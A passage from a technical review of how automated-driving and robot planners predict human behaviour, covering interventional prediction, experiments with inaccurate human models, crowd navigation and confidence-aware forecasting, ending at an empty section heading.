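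*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) identifies this as a flaw in how researchers train and test conditional prediction. During training, the network receives the complete future path of one recorded vehicle and learns to predict the others. That vehicle's driver was reacting to the others, so the path contains clues about what they did. When a planner later supplies its own plan as the path, the network treats the plan as the same kind of clue. It then predicts people's behavior as if they knew the plan in advance, whereas real people can react only to what the car has done so far.

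Tang and colleagues propose *interventional prediction* instead. In their notation, a conditional prediction is

p(x_h | x₀, x_r)

and an interventional prediction is

p(x_h | x₀, do(x_r))

where x₀ is the starting situation, x_h the human car's future path and x_r the robot car's. The symbol do(x_r), from the mathematical theory of causality, means that the robot follows the path x_r regardless of what the human does. Under an intervention, the human's behaviour at any moment can depend on the robot's earlier movements but not on its later ones.

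In an example that demonstrates the difference, two cars are heading for the same crossing point, both 15 metres away. The human car travels at 8 m/s. The robot car travels at 5 m/s and plans to accelerate at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s. The human driver follows a version of the Intelligent Driver Model with random variation in acceleration. The car that would reach the crossing sooner at its current speed has priority, and a driver without priority treats the crossing as a place to stop.

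The human's car has priority at first because it is 1.9 seconds from the crossing and the robot is three seconds away. If the human holds speed, priority passes to the robot after 0.75 seconds, when the human is 9 metres from the crossing. If the human never brakes, the cars reach the crossing about an eighth of a second apart.

Tang and colleagues' conditional forecast predicted how the human would have behaved if another human driver, in the robot's place, had driven the planned path. Such a driver would be unlikely to accelerate hard towards the crossing without priority, so the forecast favours cases in which the human car slowed early and gave way. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the forecast implied that the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When the robot carried out the plan, the human sometimes did not yield, and collisions occurred. Humans who did yield began braking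 much later than forecast.

A planner that relied on the conditional forecast would calculate a collision probability of zero, so no safety weight could stop it. The example shows that this can happen but not how often. The random variation in acceleration has a standard deviation of 4 m/s², more than twice the comfortable braking rate in the driver model, so drivers in this simulation fairly often brake early for no particular reason. With steadier drivers, the conditional forecast would have fewer such cases to draw on.

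### Testing a network for foreknowledge

Ordinary accuracy tests cannot reveal the flaw. They use recordings in which the vehicle's path contains clues about other people's behaviour, so a network that uses those clues will be more accurate. Tang and colleagues test whether later parts of the plan affect predictions of earlier behaviour, which would be impossible if the network treated the plan as an intervention.

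They divide a six-second path into three two-second segments and examine only the predictions for the first two seconds. For each segment they calculate a Shapley value, a game-theory measure of its share of the total improvement in accuracy. This is the average improvement from revealing the segment, taken over every combination of the other segments that the network might already have. In place of a hidden segment, the network receives guesses from another network that predicts the vehicle's path without being given it. The second and third segments should have values close to zero.

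Tang and colleagues applied the test to Trajectron++, a prediction network, using the public nuScenes dataset. Trajectron++ receives the planned path in three ways. One is a summary of the whole path, which influences the prediction from the start. They compared the original network with a version that lacked this summary.

| Contribution to predicting the first two seconds | Original network | Without the summary |
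|---|---|---|
| Seconds 0–2 of the path | 0.0636 | 0.0119 |
| Seconds 2–4 | 0.0192 | 0.0000 |
| Seconds 4–6 | 0.0179 | 0.0001 |

The figures are improvements in a likelihood score, which measures how much probability the network assigned to what actually happened. In the original network, 37% of the improvement came from future parts of the path. Removing the summary eliminated almost all of that share.

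The correction also made the network look worse on the likelihood score. Over the full six seconds, the original improved that score by 13.4% relative to a network that received no path, while the corrected version improved it by only 4.8%. A researcher choosing by that score would pick the faulty network. Tang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks set a maximum for the later segments' values and compare accuracy only among networks that stay below it.

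The measured effect is small in absolute terms. Each later segment reduced the average position error over the first two seconds by about half a centimetre, with wide variation between scenes. Tang and colleagues argue that most recorded traffic involves little interaction, so an average obscures the effect in the scenes that matter. That is plausible, but they did not connect the network to a planner, so the experiment shows a flaw in the forecast but not how many unsafe plans it would cause.

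*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* reports better planning with a conditional network than with the same network when it isn't given the car's plan. The two findings are compatible because conditional and interventional forecasts should mostly agree when a plan resembles what a human driver would have done in the same situation. They differ when the planner considers a merge that a human driver would not have attempted, which is exactly the kind of plan a heavy safety weight is meant for.

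### Predicting one step at a time

Later systems mostly avoid foreknowledge of the plan by revealing it gradually. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) describes a Waymo network that moves every road user forward in half-second steps. Each step uses only what all of them, including the automated car, have done so far. The paper justifies the interval by noting that drivers generally need at least half a second to lift off the accelerator after the vehicle ahead brakes.

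Seff and colleagues also built a version that received the other vehicle's whole path. The step-by-step version improved a standard accuracy score by 3.7% over predictions made without the path, and the whole-path version improved it by 8.2%. They attribute the difference largely to predictions that make no sense as reactions. Suppose an automated car is waiting behind another vehicle and its planner evaluates a plan to drive forward. In recordings, a waiting car usually moves off because the vehicle in front has moved. A network that receives the whole plan may therefore predict that the vehicle in front will move too, and the planner would rate a plan that drives into that vehicle as safe.

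Seff and colleagues name Tolstaya and colleagues' network as one that may be prone to this mistake. Some of the 10% reduction in error that Tolstaya and colleagues measured may therefore reflect clues in the path rather than real reactions.

Waymo's public competition for simulated road users, which Montali and colleagues describe, requires step-by-step prediction. Entries must observe the scene again ten times a second and keep the automated car's decisions separate from everyone else's. The organisers reject any entry that generates the full eight seconds at once. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) also simulates the surrounding drivers step by step. The planners of Distelzweig and colleagues and of Mustafa and colleagues use SMART in the same way. Distelzweig and colleagues call the method exact conditioning, but it has the form of an intervention in Tang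 and colleagues' sense, because the other vehicles respond only to the part of the plan already carried out.

Step-by-step prediction doesn't guarantee realistic forecasts. Mustafa and colleagues tested three simpler planners with the same step-by-step network and risk penalty as their own planner. The simpler planners collided in 15% to 25% of simulated on-ramp merges because they overestimated cooperation.

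Hidden causes can also mislead the model. Suppose that in the 100 recorded encounters, the drivers who meant to make room waved first, and the merging drivers saw the wave but the sensors did not record it. A step-by-step network would still learn that when a car starts to pull in, the other driver is about to yield. It would then predict that a driver would yield to an automated car even if the driver had not waved. Seff and colleagues acknowledge that recordings alone cannot rule out such errors. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) likewise argues that including the machine's action as an input to a learned simulator does not establish how the world would respond to an action nobody took.

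How serious this is depends on how often such hidden causes occur. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), a theoretical study of networks that choose actions by predicting sequences, concludes that treating one's own actions as evidence is harmless if no hidden cause influences both the actions and the outcomes. It also concludes that many applications may be largely unaffected. Merging is probably not one of them, because drivers negotiate with glances and gestures. Accuracy scores again do little to reveal the problem. In an artificial test in *Do-JEPA* (2026), the model with the lowest prediction error had no representation of where an action takes effect.

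Qu and colleagues had a related problem when training a network to predict collisions. Drivers brake hard when something is going wrong, so braking and danger occur together in the data, and a network can learn that braking makes a collision more likely. A planner using that network would avoid braking when it was most needed. They fixed this by giving the network a copy of each recorded sequence with harder braking and penalising it whenever it predicts more risk for the copy than for the original. This assumes that braking harder never increases risk, which is usually true but can be false in some cases, such as when another vehicle is following closely behind.

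They also collect data that ordinary recordings lack. In simulation, they let partly trained drivers make mistakes and add scripted disturbances to the car's steering and speed, then record the consequences. Because these disturbances are scripted, they are much less likely than a driver's own choices to be clues to what other road users were about to do. The network can therefore learn the consequences of actions no sensible driver would choose. But it learns how simulated road users respond, and real people may respond differently.

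## What have experiments with inaccurate human models found?

On a real road, nobody knows what a driver would have done if the automated car had acted differently, so it is hard to tell how wrong a human model was. In simulation, researchers program the "human" themselves, so they can give the planner a model that differs from this human in a known way and observe the results.

### A wrong forecast that earned more reward

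Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), tested inaccurate human models in a merge on a three-lane road. The robot car starts in the middle lane, ahead of a human car in the middle or left lane. Two trucks block the middle and right lanes further on, so the robot car must move to the left lane. It gets the most reward by merging in front of the human, who then makes room. If it lets the human pass first, it loses progress.

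The experiments compared two kinds of human model. One assumes, like Sadigh's model, that the human maximises a reward, and it learns the reward's weights by inverse reinforcement learning. The other is a neural network that predicts the human's actions from recent motion and the robot's plan, without assuming any goal. Both first learned from a human driving alone.

After this first stage, the two models made very similar predictions but led to different plans. The reward-maximising model has a built-in term for avoiding other cars, so its forecast changes with the robot's plan. If the robot moves left, the model predicts that the human will make room. The network's training data had no examples of a human reacting to another car, so its forecast hardly depended on the plan. The planner with the reward-maximising model merged ahead from the start, while the planner with the network waited.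 Comparing the two models' accuracy on that data would have revealed almost nothing about this difference.

Training the network on more data did not help when the data came from encounters with a car that drove past at constant speed, or from the planner's own encounters. Because the planner always waited, the network had no examples of anyone responding to a merge, so the planner kept waiting. The network matched the reward-maximising model only when Swamy and colleagues added examples of the merge that an ideal planner would have made, and it needed about ten times as much data. Designers have no ideal planner to collect such examples from, although recordings of people merging in front of each other might serve instead.

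So far the reward-maximising model had the advantage of being right, because the simulated human worked exactly as it assumed. Swamy and colleagues then altered the human in eight ways:

| Altered human | Difference from what the model assumes |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Does not see cars in its blind spots |
| Short-sighted | Plans one step ahead instead of five |
| Over-cautious | Swerves away if the robot car angles slightly towards its lane |
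| Different spacing | Minds a car ahead or behind more than one alongside |
| Limited control | Has half the normal limits on acceleration and turning |
| Protective of blind spots | Dislikes having a car in its blind spot |
| Panicking | Drives slowly and stops at once if a car is close behind |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay in front of the robot car |

The reward-maximising model did well even when its assumptions were wrong. With enough data, the network usually matched it but did not outperform it. This is partly because some of the altered humans (the short-sighted, limited and panicking ones) drove more slowly, which made the task easier by leaving more room to merge.

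The reward-maximising model predicted that the aggressive human driver would slow down for the robot car, but the driver slowed much less than predicted. The planner merged anyway and earned more reward with this model than with the network.

This happened because the planner's short horizon left out most of the benefit of merging, which offset the model's underestimate of the danger. Suppose merging ahead gains 4 units of progress within the horizon and 10 over the whole drive, and the model predicts a danger of 2 when the real danger is 6. With a safety weight of 1, the wrong forecast gives the merge a score of 4 − 2 = 2, so the planner merges. A correct forecast would give 4 − 6 = −2, and the planner would wait. Over the whole drive the merge is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so the planner with the wrong forecast finishes with more reward.

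The extra reward doesn't show that the merge was safe. In this example, the car exposes the driver to three times the predicted danger, and the total is positive only because the weights let progress offset that danger. With a safety weight of 1.8, the wrong forecast still favours the merge, at 4 − 3.6 = 0.4, but the merge loses 0.8 over the whole drive. Swamy and colleagues compared the models by reward, not by collisions or near misses, and describe the aggressive merge as right "at least according to the reward function we specified".

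Swamy and colleagues also warn that the result depends on the task. In an earlier version, the robot car came up behind a driver and tried to get them to move over. Most wrong forecasts still led to the right plan, because almost any forecast had the driver leaving the lane. In other tasks, a wrong model and a short horizon might combine badly. They expect that a network trained on enough suitable data would usually do better than a reward-maximising model.

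### Accurate on test data, less accurate on its own plans

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization-based lane-changing trajectory planning in mixed traffic*, found a similar gap between accuracy and reward in a planner that learns its safety term from data. Their network takes three seconds of recent motion for four vehicles and a planned lane change, and predicts the total danger over the manoeuvre. It doesn't forecast where the other drivers will go; their reactions are implicit in the danger prediction.

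Yang and colleagues trained the network on 1,317 lane changes recorded on a highway in Nanjing and 2,901 generated in the traffic simulator SUMO. They added the simulated lane changes to cover high-risk situations missing from the recordings, because an optimiser can exploit a network's errors outside its training data.

They used two measures of danger, both based on a time to collision of less than 1.5 seconds. One, which I will call exposure here only as a label, counts the time steps spent below that limit. The other, severity, adds

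1/TTC − 1/1.5

at each of those steps, where TTC is the time to collision in seconds, so it rises steeply as a crash gets closer. The planner minimises

cost = w_s · danger + 10 · discomfort + 1 · lost distance

with a safety weight w_s of 50 for exposure or 5 for severity, which has larger values.

Yang and colleagues compared two network designs. In the gated design, the traffic history can scale the planned path's effect on the predicted danger. In the simpler design, the history can only add to the predicted danger.

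| | Gated network | Simpler network |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: average error on test data | 0.287 | 0.323 |
| Exposure: average error on its own plans | 0.657 | 0.638 |
| Exposure: average cost of the plans | 51.1 | 43.0 |
| Severity: average error on test data | 2.95 | 3.51 |
| Severity: average error on its own plans | 7.23 | 6.50 |
| Severity: average cost of the plans | 51.1 | 35.2 |
| Collisions in 100 scenarios, either measure | 0 | 0 |

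The gated network was more accurate than the other network on the test data but less accurate on the plans the planner chose using it. Those plans also had a higher cost. Both networks' errors were roughly two to two and a half times as large on the plans chosen using them as on the test data. Selection and distribution shift would produce this pattern, although the 100 planning scenarios may also have been harder than the test data. The figures are absolute errors, so they don't show whether the networks underestimated or overestimated the danger.

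The gated network's plans were worse overall, but they were not more dangerous. With the exposure measure, the terms of the cost were:

| Contribution to the cost | Gated network | Simpler network |
|---|---|---|
| Danger, weighted by 50 | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| Discomfort, weighted by 10 | 22.5 | 18.1 |
| Lost distance, weighted by 1 | 4.0 | −0.8 |

Plans made with the more accurate, gated network were slightly less dangerous, while plans made with the simpler network scored better on comfort and progress. The severity measure shows the same pattern. If Yang and colleagues had scored the same plans with a safety weight about nine times higher, the gated network would have scored better overall under both measures. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy on test data can be a poor guide to a planner's score, but not that a less accurate model makes a car safer.

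Planners that minimised exposure unexpectedly produced less danger than planners that minimised severity, even when Yang and colleagues measured danger by severity (3.51 against 3.73 for the gated network, and 3.70 against 4.15 for the simpler one). Severity describes danger better, but it may be harder to learn. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few extreme values dominate training on severity, so the network learns less about the low-risk situations where most good plans lie.

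Much cruder human models led to collisions. A planner that assumed everyone else would keep a constant speed crashed in 13 of the 100 scenarios and found no plan in another 23. A planner that simulated other drivers' reactions to 125 candidate plans crashed in seven and found no plan in two. All four planners with learned safety costs completed every scenario without a collision. With only 100 runs each, these counts don't show whether one of the two network designs is safer than the other. The cost averages cover only the 61 scenarios that all six planners completed safely, so they leave out the hardest cases. The tests also took place in SUMO, which had supplied over two thirds of the training data, so the simulated drivers were similar to those the networks had been trained on.

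### Assuming cooperation, freezing, and keeping options open

A planner can also make a bad forecast from a good human model. *Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in the CARLA driving simulator with three manoeuvres: turning left across an oncoming car, overtaking, and turning right into an occupied lane. In each one, the other car may or may not yield, and the robot car can find out by starting the manoeuvre and watching the response.

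Take the left turn, and suppose the oncoming driver yields half the time. Turning scores 10 if the driver yields and −100 if not. Waiting scores 4 either way. If a is the robot's action, h the driver's action and R(a, h) the score, three kinds of planner value the situation as follows:

fixed plan: max_a E_h[R(a, h)] = 4

joint plan: max_a max_h R(a, h) = 10

contingent plan: E_h[max_a R(a, h)] = 7

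Here E_h is the average over what the driver might do. A planner with a fixed plan must choose before the driver shows any intention. Turning averages −45, so it waits. A joint planner chooses the driver's action along with its own, as if it controlled both cars. It chooses for the driver to yield and for itself to turn. A contingent planner postpones the decision, then turns if the driver yields and waits otherwise, which averages 7.

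Rhinehart and colleagues' joint planner penalises unlikely futures by adding the logarithm of the probability that the human model gives to the chosen future. But this penalty grows slowly as the probability falls. Even if the driver yields only one time in ten, turning in front of a yielding driver scores 10 − 2.3 = 7.7, while waiting as the driver carries on scores 4 − 0.1 = 3.9, so the planner still turns. Raising the safety weight would not change this, because the chosen future contains no collision to penalise.

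Each planner ran 30 times per manoeuvre, at locations that were not in the training data. A run counted as near-expert if the car reached its goal as fast as an expert would, without any near-collision.

| Planner | Reached the goal, of 90 | Near-expert left turns, of 30 | Near-expert overtaking, of 30 | Near-expert right turns, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint plan | 82 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
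| Contingent plan | 83 | 28 | 27 | 27 |

The fixed planner always reached its goal but never at an expert's pace, because it waited for the other car to go first. The joint planner had a near-collision every time the other car did not yield. It still reached its goal about as often as the contingent planner, so a test that counted only completed manoeuvres would not have revealed the danger.

The joint and contingent planners used the same learned model, and the fixed planner had a perfect list of the paths the other car might take, so the differences came mainly from how the planners used their forecasts. The experiment was a weaker test of what happens when the model is wrong, because the other car followed a script and the training data came from similar scripts that included refusals to yield. A contingent plan prepares only for responses that the model can predict, so it could still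 be unprepared for a driver who yields and then changes their mind.

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) compared two related planners in 50 scenes of recorded traffic. One plans around the single most probable forecast for each road user. The other prepares separate branches for several forecasts and keeps the start of every branch identical, so that it can choose between them later. Both planners used eight sources of forecasts, ranging from simple extrapolation to large neural networks and including a perfect forecast taken from the recording.

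Depending on the forecasts, the single-forecast planner caused a collision in five to nine of the 50 scenes, and the branching planner in one to four. With perfect forecasts, the counts were six and one. The single-forecast planner's six collisions happened even though its score includes a penalty for getting close to predicted paths, so an accurate human model is not enough to prevent collisions. Branching probably doesn't explain the branching planner's better result with perfect forecasts, because there is only one future to prepare for. That planner also calculates which corridors the car can safely drive through, which may have made the difference.

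Better forecasts improved the driving only up to a point. With the branching planner, simple extrapolation gave an overall driving score of 0.748 out of 1, and the learned models scored between 0.790 and 0.850. The highest score came from a network with 86% fewer parameters than its full-sized version and an average error of 0.98 metres in the test scenes. The most accurate network, with an average error of 0.87 metres, scored 0.837. Their collision counts, one and three, are too close to rank them. Average errors on large datasets can also mislead. The test scenes were chosen for their close interactions, and the most accurate network's error was about 50% higher in them than across the wider dataset.

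*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes such disagreements partly to distribution shift. Tests on recordings can still be useful if they measure the right things. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), a score combining collision avoidance, staying on the road and progress ranked eight driving systems in nearly the same order as a closed-loop test. The rank correlation was 0.90, though with only eight systems the true value could be as low as about 0.5. Earlier studies had found no reliable relationship between closed-loop results and average distance from the recorded path.

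### How much of the evidence involves real people?

No real person drove in any of the experiments described so far in this section. Swamy and colleagues simulated humans as optimisers, Rhinehart and colleagues had them follow a script, and Yang and colleagues took them from a traffic simulator. Bouzidi and colleagues replayed the paths of real road users, who could not react to the car. The collision figures therefore measure how planners perform against other programs or recordings.

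Scarì and colleagues note that researchers mostly evaluate planners of this kind in simulation without human drivers, and that studies with real drivers often analyse only a few example encounters. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) points out that experiments with physical vehicles are costly, risky and hard to scale. As a cheaper alternative, it offers a simulator in which people drive among planner-controlled cars, and demonstrates it with two planners.

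Scarì and colleagues ran the most direct recent test with real drivers, a virtual-reality merging experiment that used Sadigh's planner. They left the few collisions out of their further analysis, so it is unclear from the study whether the planner had wrongly predicted that the drivers would yield.

Their questionnaire suggests why a single human model may fail. Of the 20 participants, 13 noticed that some cars behaved differently from others. Five of these said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, and seven said they became more cautious. A model that gives every driver the same reward weights would be unlikely to predict both reactions well.

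People also respond differently to different styles of automated driving. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed data from 50 licensed drivers who met three kinds of automated car at an intersection in a virtual-reality simulator. One always yielded, one never did, and one decided whether to yield using a network trained on encounters between human drivers. None of the three optimised a weighted score.

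For each combination of automated car and traffic situation, Broaddus and colleagues fitted a formula to predict the driver's acceleration or braking from the recent positions of both vehicles. In one situation where the automated car went first, drivers braked as the yielding car or the human-trained car came close, but accelerated behind the car that never yielded, because it cleared the intersection quickly. In another, where neither vehicle clearly had priority, drivers accelerated earlier when they faced the yielding car.

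The formulas are rough. Broaddus and colleagues report that every one had a mean squared error below 1, but acceleration was on a scale from −1 to 1, so always predicting zero would also give an error of no more than 1. Most of the formulas did better than that limit, and the differences between cars are plausible. These differences matter for the safety weight because changing the weight changes how the car drives. If a designer raises it and the car yields more often, people may start to go first more often, and a human model fitted to their earlier behaviour will then mispredict them.

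## Should the planner grow more cautious when its predictions fail?

A designer could guard against a wrong human model by making the planner allow for almost anything a person might do. In a crowd, a planner that cautious may not move at all. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, call this the freezing robot problem and note that the robot may also make needless evasive movements. The freezing robot problem also keeps cars from merging in dense traffic.

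A planner may stop moving because its forecasts spread out over time. Suppose a person is walking towards a robot along a corridor 3 metres wide, and the standard deviation of the person's predicted sideways position grows by 0.3 metres every second. After one second, the band that contains the person with 95% probability is 1.2 metres wide, which leaves room to pass. After four seconds it is 4.7 metres wide, so it fills the corridor and no path avoids it. Increasing the safety weight then only makes standing still score better relative to moving.

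Trautman and Krause argue that this uncertainty is not the real cause. Trautman (2013) gives the full argument in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. Suppose the planner predicts everyone's path perfectly. It then scores each robot path by its length and by how it conflicts with those fixed paths. As more people enter the same space, their paths fill it, and even the best robot path scores badly. Uncertainty makes this worse by spreading each person's predicted position over more of the floor, but removing it does not clear a route. Two people walking shoulder to shoulder are enough to block a narrow passage, even if they would gladly step apart.

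### Counting on people to make room

People get through crowds because they avoid each other jointly. Trautman's remedy is to include this in the forecast, by treating the robot as one more member of the crowd:

P(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) ∝ ψ · p(f_R) · p(f_1) · … · p(f_n)

Here f_R is the robot's path, f_1 to f_n are the people's paths, and each p is a forecast for one of them alone, given what the sensors have observed so far. The factor ψ makes close passes improbable. For every pair and every time step, it includes the term

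1 − α · exp(−d² / (2h²))

where d is the distance between the two, h is a safety margin and α is the strength of the repulsion, which Trautman set between 0.9 and 0.99. With α = 0.99, the term is 0.01 if the two coincide, 0.40 at a distance of h, and 0.99 at three times that distance. The planner finds the most probable combination of paths and sends the robot along its own part of it.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this is still a weighted trade-off. One time step of complete overlap lowers the score by 4.6. Assuming that a person moves three standard deviations from their expected position lowers it by 4.5, at least in a simplified case with one time step. The planner can therefore prefer a forecast in which a person swerves, though this is unlikely, over one in which the robot gives way. Rhinehart and colleagues' joint planner had the same weakness.

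Trautman rejects forecasts conditioned on the robot's plan because they assume that everyone will give way, which he argues would produce an obnoxious and possibly dangerous robot. His joint model also assumes cooperation, but he expects observations to correct that assumption. As the robot approaches somebody who is not making room, the evidence should outweigh the prior expectation, and the robot should go around them.

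He tested this in a student cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology, where a wheeled robot had to cross 6 metres of lunchtime crowd at no more than 0.3 metres per second. A run counted as unsafe if he had to stop the robot because a collision seemed imminent.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Models cooperation, with one goal per person | 89 | 28% |
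| Models cooperation, with several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |

The planner in the top row used a more detailed model of people's goals than the cooperative planner did, yet it performed worse. Modelling cooperation therefore seems to have mattered more than forecasting individuals well. Many of the top planner's unsafe runs happened when it tried to creep around the crowd along a wall, so a more open room might have narrowed the difference. All the planners consistently failed above about 0.8 people per square metre. Trautman also tested a cautious planner that chose the highest speed it predicted to be safe. It could not advance through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre, and in effect waited for them to thin out.

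Trautman designed the cooperative planners and also decided when to stop the robot, so the counts depend partly on his judgement. He also walked close behind the robot, which probably affected how people reacted. The robot moved slowly enough that a person's refusal to make room became obvious before contact. When a car merges at motorway speed, its planner has much less time to correct a mistaken prediction from what it observes.

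### Confidence that follows the evidence

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, let the planner's caution vary. Like Sadigh's, their human model makes better-scoring actions exponentially more likely, but it adds a coefficient β:

P(u | x; β) = exp(β · Q(x, u)) / Σ_u′ exp(β · Q(x, u′))

x is the person's position, u is an action, and Q(x, u) is the value of that action for reaching the person's assumed goal. The sum in the denominator covers every available action u′. A large β makes the best action almost certain, while β = 0 makes all actions equally likely. Researchers traditionally call β the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the model's reliability, because a person who walks around a puddle the robot cannot see is rational but fits the model badly.

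After each observed action, the planner updates its belief b(β):

new b(β) ∝ P(u | x; β) · old b(β)

Suppose the model assumes that a person is heading for a door 5 metres ahead. As in Fisac and colleagues' example, Q is minus the length of the step and minus the distance then left to the door. Each step is 1 metre long and goes straight ahead or diagonally to either side. For β, take the high and low values that Fisac and colleagues used in their experiments:

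| Step | Q | Probability if β = 10 | Probability if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | −5.00 | 0.943 | 0.337 |
| Diagonally left | −5.35 | 0.028 | 0.331 |
| Diagonally right | −5.35 | 0.028 | 0.331 |

The planner starts out 90% confident that β = 10. The person then steps diagonally left, and the probability of β = 10 becomes

0.9 · 0.0283 / (0.9 · 0.0283 + 0.1 · 0.3314) = 0.43

Another step to the left lowers it to about 0.02.

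Now suppose the robot plans to pass on the person's left and would hit them if they stepped left next. Averaged over both values of β, the predicted probability of a leftward step rises from 0.059 at the start to 0.189 after one such step. With a safety weight of 50, the penalty for passing rises from 2.9 to 9.5. If passing gains 4 units of task utility over waiting, the planner switches from passing to waiting, although the weight hasn't changed.

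Lower confidence raises the predicted danger in some places and reduces it in others. In the same example, the probability that the person's next step is straight ahead falls from 0.88 to 0.58, so a plan that crosses directly in front of them looks safer. Over a longer forecast, a low β can spread the probability across so many places that hardly any single one looks dangerous.

Fisac and colleagues' planner limits the predicted collision probability to 1% instead of weighting it, but the changing forecast works the same way. They track about ten values of β and let old evidence fade so that confidence can recover. To save time, they approximate the collision probability of a whole plan by its highest value at any single moment, which they acknowledge is optimistic. A plan with ten moments of 0.9% risk each would meet the limit, although its total risk would be 8.6% if the moments were independent.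 Fisac and colleagues argue that the risks are strongly correlated, because people move continuously, and that frequent replanning compensates for the risk the approximation leaves out.

They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone, that had to cross the same space. They compared the adaptive planner with planners that kept β at 10 or at 0.05:

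- When people walked straight to a goal the model knew about, all three planners did about equally well on distance from the person and on travel time.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the model did not include, the adaptive planner almost always kept a safe distance, and it generally stayed further away than either fixed planner. It also arrived sooner.
- When people visited two known goals and then walked to an unknown one, all three planners kept similar distances, but the adaptive planner was several seconds faster than the other two.

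Surprisingly, the planner with permanently low confidence came closer to people in the spill test than the adaptive planner did. This may be because its forecasts were spread thinly, though Fisac and colleagues do not test that explanation. The two fixed confidence values were extremes, so the comparison doesn't show whether a moderate fixed value would have done as well as the adaptive planner. The walks were recordings, so nobody could react to the drone, and the human model also assumes that people ignore it.

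That assumption matters when an automated car merges. Before the car moves over, the driver in the next lane holds a steady speed, as the model predicts, so the planner's confidence in the model rises. But how the driver will respond to the merge is uncertain, and the planner has no evidence about that until the merge begins.

### How long it takes to notice

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculate how quickly such a planner can learn. They treat learning as a physical system whose state consists of the person's position and the planner's current belief. Each action by the person changes both. Working backwards from the belief the planner should reach, they find the fastest and slowest sequences of actions that lead there.

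They applied this to confidence-aware prediction in a simulated bookshop, where the model assumes a person is walking to the door. β is either 1 or 0, and the planner observes the person every 0.45 seconds. Even if the person behaves in the most revealing way possible, the planner needs two to six observations (0.9 to 2.72 seconds) to become 90% sure its model is wrong. The person can walk up to 1.6 metres in that time.

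The delay in detecting a model error depends on where the person is. In the open space near the door, someone who walks away from it reveals the error at once. In a cramped corner, the only way out may lead towards both the door and other destinations, so no step shows which one the person is heading for. Detection also takes longer if the planner starts out confident in the model. Bajcsy and colleagues recommend that robots stay more cautious around people in confined spaces. Their figures are for a slow pedestrian and infrequent observations, so they do not apply to cars, but no planner can react to a model error before the person's behaviour reveals it.

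The worst-case time is useful for contingent planners like the one Rhinehart and colleagues tested, which are safe only if they have enough information when they commit to one possibility. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated an automated car turning left at an intersection while an oncoming driver either went straight or turned left. The planner's prior favoured the driver's true manoeuvre, favoured the wrong one, or gave both equal probability.

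| When the planner commits | Prior belief | Average smallest gap between cars | Average distance left to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (prepares for both throughout) | – | 0.73 m | 6.88 m |
| After 0.33 seconds | Correct | 0.19 m | 5.13 m |
| After 0.33 seconds | Equal | −0.76 m | 6.10 m |
| After 0.33 seconds | Wrong | −1.55 m | 5.13 m |
| After the worst-case learning time | Correct | 0.58 m | 2.33 m |
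| After the worst-case learning time | Equal | 0.55 m | 3.42 m |
| After the worst-case learning time | Wrong | 0.54 m | 5.25 m |

A negative gap means the cars overlapped. Committing after a third of a second led to collisions unless the prior was right. Waiting for the worst-case time kept the average gap above half a metre whatever the prior, and the car still got further than one that never committed. But the gaps had standard deviations of about 0.8 metres, so some runs may still have ended in collisions.

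The worst-case time also depends on the human model. A driver who could do anything might hide their intention indefinitely, so Bajcsy and colleagues exclude actions that are too unlikely under the model for a driver with that intention. If a driver starts to yield and then changes their mind, the planner could take longer than the calculated worst case to infer their intention.

Timing limits what extra caution can achieve. If an automated car is still in its lane when its forecast of human behaviour becomes less certain, the planner can keep it there. If the car is already halfway across the line, continuing, going back and stopping may all look dangerous, and freezing there does not make anyone safer.

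### Switching to a better model

A planner can respond to a bad forecast by becoming less certain or by using a different human model. In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021) give a simulated car three models of increasing complexity. The first assumes that the driver keeps a constant speed and heading. The second assumes that the driver pursues a goal and expects the automated car to keep its velocity. The third is Sadigh's model, in which the driver responds optimally to the car's plan. Planning takes about twice as long with the second model as with the first, and about four times as long with the third.

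At each step, the method compares what the driver just did with what the current model predicted, and estimates how much reward the planner would have gained from a correct prediction. If the gain exceeds a penalty for the extra computing time, the planner switches to the most complex model. It switches back to a simpler model when doing so would lose little reward.

Sripathy and colleagues tested three situations from 30 starting positions each: a bottleneck, a merge into a tight gap, and making room for another driver. In the bottleneck and the merge, switching between models earned nearly as much reward as always using the best model, with much less computation. In the merge, only the most complex model predicted that the driver would yield, and the planner needed it only during the manoeuvre. When computation was penalised heavily, the planner switched late and lost reward. The loss was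 largest when making room for another driver, because the benefit came several steps after the decision and the method estimates only the next step.

This saves computing time, but it is weak protection against model error. The method assumes that the most complex model is also the most accurate, and the simulated driver in these tests did not contradict that assumption. If the most complex model overestimates cooperation, a failed prediction will make the planner switch to the model most likely to make it cut in. The decision to switch also depends on what the driver has already done, so it has the same delay as learning β.

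### Allowing for people who ignore the robot

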